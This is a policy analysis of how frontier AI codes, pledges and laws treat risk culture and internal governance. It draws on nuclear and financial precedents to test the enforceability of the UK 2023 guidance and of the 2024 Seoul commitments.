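# Safety and risk culture provisions in frontier AI codes, frameworks and laws

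## What is risk culture, and what would make a rule about it enforceable?

Risk culture is the set of shared norms and habits that shape how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk. Nuclear engineers and bank supervisors worked on the idea for decades before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has also appeared in official texts on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models of the day. Governments and standards bodies now ask developers of these models to name the people who answer for risk, fund their work and let staff object. In the European Union, companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept a numbered Measure "to promote a healthy risk culture". It is not obvious how a regulator could enforce such a clause or how a company could breach it.

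### Safety culture, the nuclear original

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the older term, *safety culture*, in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Other writers on nuclear plants used the term before anyone had settled its meaning, and INSAG returned to it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists cite as INSAG-4.

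INSAG defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure nuclear plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording keeps this definition almost intact but replaces nuclear plant safety with "protection and safety". The radiological protection glossary ICRPaedia reproduces the 2016 wording in *Safety culture* (2019).

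In INSAG's account, safety culture consists of the framework of policies, duties, resources and reviews that management supplies and the way staff at all levels respond to it. INSAG called the concept "attitudinal as well as structural" and held that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

INSAG also saw a problem that any later rule-maker would face, which is that attitudes are intangible and an assessor has to infer them from tangible signs. It expected every organisation to reply that it already did everything described, so it added an appendix of more than a hundred questions. An assessor could answer some of them from records, such as whether formal board meetings include agenda items on safety. Others require conversation and judgement, such as how the standing of the senior safety manager compares with that of the heads of other functions, or whether managers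 reward people who pass on concerns. INSAG meant the questions for self-examination and said they were not a Yes/No checklist.

### Culture and governance

A *governance provision* is a rule about structures that a drafter can write down, such as roles, committees, budgets and reporting lines. A company can satisfy such a rule by appointing a chief risk officer with a staff and a direct line to the board, and still punish the engineer who brings that officer bad news. After one or two such cases, the officer will hear mostly good news. How the company treats people who report bad news is part of its culture, which the organisation chart doesn't show.

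INSAG included both governance structures and attitudes in safety culture. Financial supervisors, whose vocabulary the EU Code borrows, distinguish the two more clearly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities. Its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014) treats risk culture as an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours towards risk, and the risk governance framework as the setting in which those behaviours take place. The narrower usage is more helpful here because proving compliance with a rule about a committee raises different problems from proving compliance with a rule about an attitude.

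Silicon Valley Bank shows that a company can have formal risk management and still have a poor risk culture. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial and financial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount that the bank's risk department ran an internal stress test and found the bond portfolio vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that brought it down. Kroll and colleagues attribute the outcome to incentives for short-term profit and to a culture that rejected information that threatened growth.

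Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they also warn against treating culture as an operating system that engineers can install. Appointing an official dissenter doesn't help much either. In experiments on team dynamics, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the others saw the dissent as a procedural exercise. A critic who lacks independence, access to information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

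A written rule can supply several of those conditions, especially protection from retaliation. Culture and governance are therefore distinct but overlap, and a drafter who cares about culture has good reason to write governance provisions.

### Why official texts reach inside the company

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, notes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Outsiders can rarely tell from such material under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point in arguing for whistleblower protections. It says that because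 most information about developers' practices comes from what they choose to disclose, employees are an important alternative source.

The quality of the tests depends on people. One common method is *red-teaming*, in which a group of testers attacks a model to find its weaknesses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, notes that the results can shift significantly with the composition of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. Somebody in the company decides each of these. A manager with a launch date to meet could choose a small team and a short test, find nothing, and report that truthfully. The report also notes that a failure to find risks does not mean that the risks are low.

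Brundage and colleagues write that developers compete on capability and speed while also judging whether their own systems are too dangerous to release, and that safety teams can face internal pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. The paper gives an example but no count, so it shows that the conflict of interest exists but not how often it changes a result. Bengio and colleagues found no established external mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

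The *International AI Safety Report* discusses companies' internal workings only briefly. It states that organisational culture, leadership structure and incentives affect risk management, and that leadership commitment and incentives often affect how written policies work in practice. A company may have a sound testing policy and still pay its managers by the number of launches. The mechanisms the report lists are internal review panels, advisory committees, trusts and ethics boards, all of which are matters of governance rather than culture. It also reports arguments that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment, since a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

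None of this measures culture at any developer, and the same source describes the evidence on whether AI risk management practices work in the real world as limited. It does explain why official bodies are interested in culture, since a regulator that cannot repeat the tests has to consider the people who run them.

### The kinds of instrument

Official bodies have used five kinds of instrument, which differ mainly in how a company comes under them and how easily it can leave.

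*Government guidance* describes what a government considers good practice, but companies don't have to follow it. In October 2023, shortly before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a catalogue of practices for developers.

A *voluntary pledge* is a promise that companies make themselves. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to adopt risk management practices. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed another voluntary pledge, the White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors.

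A *code of practice* is more detailed and usually accompanies a law. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Providers (the Act's word for developers) may sign the code or demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

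With a *certifiable standard*, a company pays an independent body to audit it and receives a certificate if it passes. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI.

A *statute* applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they agree to it. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, imposes duties on safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

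### Four tests of enforceability

Whether a clause is enforceable depends on whether it is binding, specific, checkable and backed by sanctions. These four tests apply to each clause rather than to the whole instrument, because even a statute can contain a clause that nobody could breach, and a voluntary code can include requirements that an inspector could quickly check.

A clause is *binding* if an identifiable company, office or person owes the duty and cannot drop it at will. Statutes meet this test most easily. A company can abandon a pledge with only some embarrassment. Codes and standards fall in between, because a company chooses whether to sign up but loses something by leaving, such as a certificate or an easier way to show that it obeys the law.

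A *specific* clause lets a reader describe in advance what a breach would look like. This is hard to do for culture, and finance has not solved the problem. The FSB declined to define a "target" culture and instead gave supervisors guidance for assessing each institution's own. Participants in a stocktake of supervisors by Starling Insights, which publishes on culture and conduct risk in finance, still recognised that culture has no commonly agreed definition, which makes it hard to discuss, let alone assess. Starling's parent company sells services in this field and so has an interest in the problem, but the FSB's own approach confirms that an agreed definition is lacking.

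A clause is *checkable* if someone outside the company can obtain evidence of compliance. To answer questions about an organisation, Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to governance records and staff interviews as well as to the models. They say governance and safety culture change more slowly and need periodic deep assessment, whereas software can monitor a model's behaviour continuously. Access may not be enough, however. A participant quoted by Starling Insights argued that supervisors need a clear mandate to look beyond policies and codes at how formal governance works in practice.

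Finally, a clause is *sanctioned* if a breach has a consequence, such as a fine, an order to change course or the loss of a certificate. Sanctions are difficult to apply to culture for two reasons. First, an interviewee told Starling Insights that culture is a shared responsibility, which diffuses accountability, though the interviewee still thought personal liability could restrain the worst conduct. Second, sanctions can encourage people to conceal errors. The IAEA group had earlier warned managers of this, although it accepted discipline for gross negligence and repeated deficiency. Regulators face the same risk, since a company that expects a fine for every problem it reports will report fewer.

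Two invented clauses that differ only in wording show how the tests work. Suppose that both are in the same statute, apply to the same developer and carry the same fine, and that the regulator can demand documents.

| Test | "The board shall meet quarterly on risk" | "Leaders shall value safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The board owes the duty. | Someone owes a duty, but "leaders" could mean directors, executives or team heads. |
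| Specific | A quarter without a meeting is a breach. | No particular act or omission is clearly a breach. |
| Checkable | Dated agendas and minutes settle the matter. | The regulator will find speeches and policy statements, which any company can produce. |
| Sanctioned | The regulator can fine the company for a missed meeting. | The fine exists, but it is hard to see what finding would trigger it. |

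The first clause passes, though its wording is a little loose. A better draft would specify whether ten minutes at the end of a budget meeting counts as meeting "on risk". The larger weakness is that the board can comply fully and still learn nothing, because the engineer's warning never reached the agenda. The second clause is meant to address that failure but would almost never catch it.

A vague legal duty can still be enforceable. The duty to take reasonable care is hardly more precise on its face than a duty to maintain a healthy risk culture, but courts enforce it because decades of cases and professional custom have established what it requires. A risk culture duty could become enforceable in the same way if regulators published decisions and companies settled on common practice. Frontier AI has little of that history, and Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards of care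 for deploying these systems as unsettled.

A drafter could also follow INSAG and replace the attitude with its tangible signs. The second clause might then read: "Each year the company shall show the regulator every safety concern that staff raised, its response, and any later change in the pay or position of the person who raised it." This version is specific and checkable, and it comes much closer to detecting a case like the punished engineer's than a count of board meetings does. But it is also a governance provision, open to the mechanical compliance that INSAG feared. Kroll and colleagues list symbolic compliance and easily gamed standards among the hazards they found in past disasters. A manager could easily game this clause by discouraging staff from raising concerns, so that there would be fewer to report.

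## What did the UK government ask of developers in 2023?

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, asked the leading developers of frontier AI to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October, five days before the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's companion page to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which collects the policies, also lists Inflection, a smaller developer.

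On the same day, the government published its own paper, partly to help readers interpret and compare the answers. Most of it covers testing, securing and monitoring models, but a few passages discuss how developers should run their organisations.

### A menu of 42 practices

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) groups 42 practices under nine processes. The first process, *responsible capability scaling*, asks a developer to decide in advance what level of risk would make it add safeguards or pause work on a model. Six more processes cover matters on which many leading companies had already made promises in July 2023:

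- model evaluations and red-teaming;
- model reporting and information sharing;
- security controls, including protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model);
- reporting of vulnerabilities;
- identifiers for AI-generated material; and
- research on the risks of AI.

The government added two processes, on preventing misuse and on auditing training data.

The UK government described its 2023 paper as a "potential menu" for "a very small number of AI organisations". It said the paper was not policy that anyone must enact. It recommended no particular combination of practices and left developers to judge which ones applied to them. Some developers already followed some of the practices, while academics and civil society groups were still discussing others. The government accepted that a few might prove infeasible or undesirable.

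### Accountability, resources and culture in the text

The UK government's fullest passage on internal governance is the last of the seven practices under responsible capability scaling. In its heading, the government tells developers to "commit to robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms", alongside external verification. It then tells them to "introduce" accountability mechanisms, "establish" effective risk governance and "provide" internal checks and balances. These instructions are general, and a developer could follow them without adopting any of the specific measures given as examples. Accountability "may include" board sign-off for the scaling policy and named individuals who answer for key decisions. Checks and balances "may include" a separation of roles within risk management.

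Under the same process, the government asked developers to define risk thresholds so precisely that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It set no comparable standard for governance, although one would have been easier to write, since whether a board has approved a policy is a yes-or-no question.

The government's guidance was firmer on security. The first step in its practice on insider risk, the danger that an employee steals or leaks something valuable, is to "ensure board-level responsibility for protective security". On this wording, the board has a definite role in preventing employees from stealing a model's weights, but its role in approving the policy that decides when a model is too dangerous to build is optional. One plausible reason is that the security section draws on established guidance from two UK security agencies, whereas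 scaling policies were only weeks old.

The paper says little about resources. It says developers should "devote resources" to assessing risk before they train a model as well as before they release it, and that "active increases in investment in safety, security, and monitoring may be valuable". It gives no budget, staffing level or share of computing power that a company could be measured against.

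It also contains no practice for employees who believe that their employer is taking too much risk. The process for reporting vulnerabilities is meant for outsiders, such as a researcher who has found a way around a model's safeguards. The section on insider risk calls for clear reporting procedures, but it deals with employees as a possible threat. The passage closest to such a practice advises developers to keep lines of communication open for feedback on product security, "both internally and externally", but the legal protection it recommends is for security researchers. The document does not mention whistleblowers, retaliation or a confidential channel to the board.

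The government's paper uses the word "culture" twice. Under risk assessment, the government asked developers to create "a culture that takes seriously the significant uncertainty" in predictions about frontier models. Under security training, it called it "crucial" to establish "a positive security culture", in which leaders set an example and staff understand the consequences of their decisions. The first phrase comes closer to risk culture as a whole, because a team's decisions depend on whether it treats a clean test result as provisional or as permission to launch. But the paper gives no tangible signs of either culture, such as the questions INSAG had drawn up for nuclear operators. The word does not appear in the practice on accountability or in the process for reporting vulnerabilities.

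### How the companies described themselves

In their answers on internal governance, companies differed in how clearly they identified who makes decisions. Microsoft named Brad Smith, its president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, as joint chairs of a Responsible AI Council that dealt with difficult questions. Designated vice presidents were accountable for responsible AI in the product groups. Microsoft also described a Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI under procedures dating from 2021. The board had reviewed GPT-4 before release.

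According to OpenAI (2023), that board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, but not decisions to train them. OpenAI promised that a forthcoming document, the Preparedness Framework, would set out a governance structure for the earlier stages. Under the framework, published in December, the chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions and the company would keep its own board informed, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

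OpenAI also planned to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This promise was unusually measurable, because an auditor with access to the company's records could have checked the figure.

Google DeepMind (2023) described a Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of its senior leaders that had met regularly for more than five years. The council "makes recommendations" about whether a project should proceed and on what conditions, but DeepMind did not say in its description of the council who makes the final decision.

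Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* is a short summary of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. This was a stronger promise about conduct than the other three companies made, but the summary names no director, officer or reporting route for staff. The full policy is longer, so the omission does not show that Anthropic lacked such arrangements.

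OpenAI appears to have revised its answer after publishing it. In October 2023, reviewers quoted a sentence explaining why the company called its policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". In a later archived copy, the same sentence explains the name "Preparedness Framework" instead. The change looks harmless, but a company could rewrite a substantive promise just as easily.

### The Cambridge scores

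Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the answers for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Fifteen researchers took part in what they called a rapid review. For each of the 42 practices, a company received two points if its answer met the practice, one if it might have and none if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score.

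| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data: it seemed to think the question concerned only user data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Scaling: it was still preparing its policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Scaling: it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling: it had not yet published its policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting: it made no commitment to third-party audits |
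| Meta | 48% | Security controls and prevention of misuse |

The scores are a weak measure of internal governance. Every practice carried equal weight, so the one on accountability was worth two points out of 84, and a developer with no internal accountability could have scored almost 98%.

Timing may also have lowered some scores. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* notes that Anthropic answered the government in a letter of 5 October, which was three weeks before the paper came out. Google DeepMind recalled being asked about seven areas rather than nine. The government showed the companies the paper before publication, but a company may still have lost points for not addressing a practice it hadn't been asked about.

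Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also treated the 42 practices as best practice, which was more than the government had claimed. The government conceded in its press release that the field had not yet established any safety best practices for frontier AI. A low score therefore meant that a company had left out many of the practices, which the government had expressly allowed. The review was still valuable because it gave the public a way to compare the companies, which the government had not provided.

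The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, published a harsher assessment, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). In it, Nate Soares found none of the six policies close to adequate, though he too ranked Anthropic first and Meta last. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely, thought they contained little to evaluate. One company offered up to $15,000 for bug reports and another up to $20,000, and he doubted that the difference mattered.

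Soares argued that a company's conduct matters more than its written answers, and he called independent risk assessments "glaringly missing" from the government's request. That criticism is a little unfair, because the accompanying paper recommends outside evaluators for models and mentions independent audits. But the government had not proposed the stronger measure Soares wanted, a panel of independent actuaries who would estimate how dangerous each company was and help decide whether it should continue at all.

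### The paper against the four tests

The paper is not binding, and it states that it was not meant to impose duties. The companies' published answers at least identify who made each promise, but a company can withdraw its promise. Anthropic has since loosened its scaling pledge, which Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described as core to the company's safety effort.

The passages vary in how specific they are. A developer could clearly breach the provisions on board sign-off and named individuals if they said "shall" instead of "may". The provisions on "robust and meaningful" accountability and a positive security culture would be too vague to breach even then. The Cambridge review offers some evidence of the effect of loose wording. Every company met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too broadly or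 vaguely. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of Anthropic's policy with the UK guidance, recommended that developers define verifiable risk thresholds. The government's paper asks for thresholds of that kind, and this request is precise enough for an outside reader to check a policy against it.

The UK government's suggestions on reporting came closest to being checkable. Under information sharing, it suggested that developers tell the "relevant government authorities" how they had set up their internal governance, and update this information regularly, perhaps every 12 months. Under scaling, it asked them to share which teams and individuals took part at each stage of risk management. It also wanted reports of both near-misses and actual incidents. With this information, an official could have compared a company's organisation chart with what happened in a near-miss.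 But officials could not have demanded any of it, and the government acknowledged that the relevant authorities might not exist yet.

There was no sanction. A company with a poor answer risked only embarrassment, and it was academics who supplied most of that.

### After Bletchley

The summit shifted attention from companies to their models. According to the UK government's account, several countries and developers agreed on 2 November to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. Testing may identify a dangerous model, but it provides little information about who in the company decided to build it or whether anyone objected.

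The government wrote that the paper would need regular updates. The paper's GOV.UK page still shows only the original date, and a label on the companion page attributes it to the Conservative government that left office in 2024.

Responsible capability scaling, the first practice on the UK paper's list, outlasted the paper itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, traces published safety frameworks from the first company policies of September 2023 to the Seoul pledge of May 2024, and refers to guidance in the EU Code and California's SB 53. The UK paper came early in that sequence, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy. Later texts resemble the paper, but this does not prove that their drafters borrowed from it. Later assessors gave internal governance more weight than the Cambridge team had.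 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which applies 65 criteria to 12 frameworks, includes risk governance as one of its four dimensions.

Companies have kept some of the internal bodies they described in 2023, though they had no legal duty to do so. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December 2025 that its Responsibility and Safety Council was still reviewing ethics and safety assessments.

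The UK government's priorities shifted. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the changes as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", Fortune (2025) reported. By early October 2026 the UK still had no statute specific to frontier AI, so no such law required a developer to obtain board approval for its scaling policy or name the person who answers for a release. Developers now have stronger reasons to write their frameworks for other governments. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published to explain how its practices met emerging legal requirements, cited California's law and the EU Code as examples.

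## What did companies pledge at Seoul in 2024?

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK's paper of the previous October had been a list of government suggestions, but at Seoul the companies themselves all made the same promises. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists "accountable governance structures" among the main results.

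In the summit's own declaration, governments only "note" the companies' commitments, but they support work to put an earlier G7 code of conduct into practice (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

### Three outcomes in eight paragraphs

The companies made their promises in eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

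- **Outcome 1 (paragraphs I to V)** is about managing risk. Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models and set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They will explain how they intend to keep risks below those thresholds. If they cannot, they commit "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all. They will also keep investing in their ability to do these things.
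- **Outcome 2 (paragraph VI)** is about accountability inside the company.
- **Outcome 3 (paragraphs VII and VIII)** is about openness to outsiders, including governments.

The companies also pledged to show how they had kept these promises by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

### What paragraph VI promises

The pledge under Outcome 2 is a single 28-word sentence. Companies will keep the promises in paragraphs I to V, "including by developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

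The signatories wrote "will" where the UK government had written "may", but they left out its suggestions of board sign-off and named individuals. They therefore promised to have a governance framework but didn't specify what it would contain. A company with no framework and no assigned roles would break the promise, but few large companies lack both. A company could still comply if it let an executive whose bonus depends on a launch decide whether the model is safe to launch.

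The pledge does not say how to measure whether resources are "sufficient". On the natural reading, resources are sufficient if they allow the company to keep paragraphs I to V, which makes the test circular. A company that publishes thresholds and runs its tests can cite this as evidence that its resources were sufficient. The signatories did not specify a headcount, budget or share of computing power, although OpenAI had earlier promised a specific amount of computing power for safety research.

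The pledge does not mention culture. It refers to employees only as a possible threat, in a promise to invest in "insider threat safeguards" that protect model weights. The companies promised to encourage third parties, but not staff, to report problems. The pledge gives an engineer who believes that a model has crossed a threshold no reporting channel, no protection from retaliation and no right to an answer.

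The Seoul commitments state that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" and call for specific examples of intolerable risk. They set no such standard for governance, and neither did the UK government in 2023. In a separate pledge of 22 May, reproduced by the World and Japan Database (2024), companies also promised robust internal governance.

### How an outsider could check it

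Outsiders have two ways under the pledge to find out whether a company is following paragraph VI, and both depend on what the company chooses to reveal.

In paragraph VII, companies pledge to "provide public transparency" on how they implement paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The risk exception makes sense for test results that could help someone build a weapon, but it would rarely justify withholding information about governance, such as an organisation chart. The commercial exception matters more there, because a company could plausibly call its safety budget, its staffing or the minutes of a launch decision commercially sensitive. Each company weighs the harm against the benefit itself, and nobody reviews its decision.

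Companies "should still share" more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". A government could learn a lot this way about who makes which decisions at a company. But "should" is weaker than the "will" used in the rest of the list, and the pledge gives governments no right to ask for this information.

Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, the adequacy of the safety framework and the company's adherence to it. A company can comply by stating that it involves no outsiders. Journalists and legislators could still usefully quote such a statement, but they could not learn from it whether the company had assigned the roles it promised to assign.

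### The clause on changing approach

The signatories wrote in their introduction that their approaches to meeting the three outcomes, set out in paragraphs I-VIII, "may evolve" because the science is still developing. They pledged to disclose any such changes, and their reasons for them, "through public updates".

There is a good argument for such a clause, because a fixed text would have tied companies to the tests of 2024, which later models soon outgrew. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor quoted in the UK government press release, praised the commitments for allowing change. But the words in brackets, read literally, let a company alter anything in the eight paragraphs, including paragraph VI, as long as it still pursues the outcomes and explains the change. Outcome 2 on its own is only that companies are accountable for developing and deploying their models safely. On a narrower reading,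 companies may change how they keep their promises but not the promises themselves. No court or committee is responsible for deciding which reading is correct.

The choice of reading matters for the promise not to build a model whose risks a company cannot control. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, records that Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and explained the decision at length. Under the new text, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model while it believed it had a significant lead over competitors. On the literal reading, Anthropic did what the Seoul clause requires. On the narrower reading, the change is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which has no exception for a company that is level with its rivals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for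 the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

Zhu also tested how fully developers disclose changes to their frameworks. The study covers every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that Zhu could retrieve, and traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, such as a weaker obligation or a different person in charge, Zhu checked whether the developer disclosed it in its change log or announcement.

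| | All commitments | Governance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that the developer's account did not fully identify | 64% | 78% |
| Changes that the account did not point to at all | 30% | 36% |

The difference between the rows is made up of changes where the developer named the general topic but did not make clear what had changed or in which direction. Of the changes to existing commitments of all kinds, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. One developer replaced three named councils in its framework with an "appropriate governance function", which is close to the opposite of assigning roles.

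The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu was the only human coder, and the language models that repeated the coding often differed on whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part. Omitting a change from an account does not necessarily break the Seoul pledge, since the companies promised to explain changes in their approach but not to list each one. xAI's case is clearer because Zhu found no public account of any of its revisions, including one between December 2025 and June 2026 that contained 44 material changes.

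### Who published a framework

Only the promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline. Four more companies later joined the original 16. The UK government added new names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. A comparison of the first list with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, shows that the newcomers were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. The table combines METR's index with Zhu's publication dates.

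| First framework | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None |
| June or July 2024 | Naver | Magic |
| 3 to 11 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere; xAI (draft only) | None |
| After the Paris summit | None | NVIDIA (17 February 2025) |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection AI, Mistral, TII, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

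Nine of the original 16 met the deadline with a finished document. xAI met it with a draft, which it replaced in August 2025, six months after the deadline. NVIDIA published its document less than a week after the summit, an understandable delay because it had only just appeared on the official list.

METR counts IBM and Samsung separately from the companies that published nothing. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is the framework for managing severe risks that each company had promised.

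In September 2026, nineteen months after the deadline, Zhu still counted twelve companies with a framework, ten of them original signatories and two from the four that joined later. The eight without one include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) had already pointed out. In the government's press release, senior figures from Inflection, TII and Zhipu had welcomed the commitments, and Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in France.

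The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so some of the eight companies may be able to argue that they have fallen behind and have no such model. But the promise to publish did not depend on having one. Mistral responded to a related criticism in July 2026, after the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source work, because customers who download Mistral's models can build in the safety controls they need. This is an argument about who should apply safeguards, which Mistral could have included in a framework.

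A company could also publish a document without keeping the full pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies shortly after the Paris summit and found that ten had failed to meet every part of the commitment. The ten included xAI and Meta, although Meta had published on time. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found risk thresholds vague even at the companies that had done the most. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly concludes that the commitments in the published frameworks are often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company has kept them.

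### The Hiroshima code and the Chinese commitments

Two other voluntary texts from the same period deal with governance in similarly general terms. In the Hiroshima Process code of conduct of October 2023, the G7 governments ask organisations that develop advanced AI to adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management. On its own, compliance with the code would be as hard to check as compliance with paragraph VI. But in February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Participating companies answer a common set of questions, including how they have built AI risk management into their governance and whether they train their staff in it, and the OECD publishes the answers. Participation is voluntary and a company can answer vaguely, but readers can compare companies' answers. The Seoul signatories did not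 agree on a common format for describing their governance.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul, made AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, quotes the first commitment, in which the companies promise to build "safety and security risk management mechanisms", define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout development and deployment. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the alliance as urging companies to take primary responsibility for safety. As at Seoul, the commitments make the company as a whole responsible, and the quoted wording is no more precise than Seoul's about what the "mechanisms" must include.

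### Was the pledge empty?

The case against the pledge is that developers design their own commitments, revise them unilaterally and answer to no one who can make them justify a safety decision, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes in its comparison of several kinds of AI governance. The paper adds that when one developer lowers its standards, its competitors have a commercial reason to do the same. The record fits this account fairly well. Eight signatories ignored the only deadline, and the pledge attached no penalty, although breaking a public promise may in some circumstances be unlawful under other rules. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), published on the day of the announcement, called the pledge close to the best that companies could have made, but complained that hardly anyone checked what such frameworks contained or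 whether companies followed them.

Others saw the pledge as a step towards law. In the UK government press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said regulation would obviously have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic rules. The EU and California have since introduced duties concerning safety frameworks. According to Zhu, signatories of the EU Code must maintain a framework and send each update to the AI Office, while large developers in California must publish theirs and justify any material change within 30 days. These duties closely resemble two of the Seoul promises, to publish a framework and to explain changes to it.

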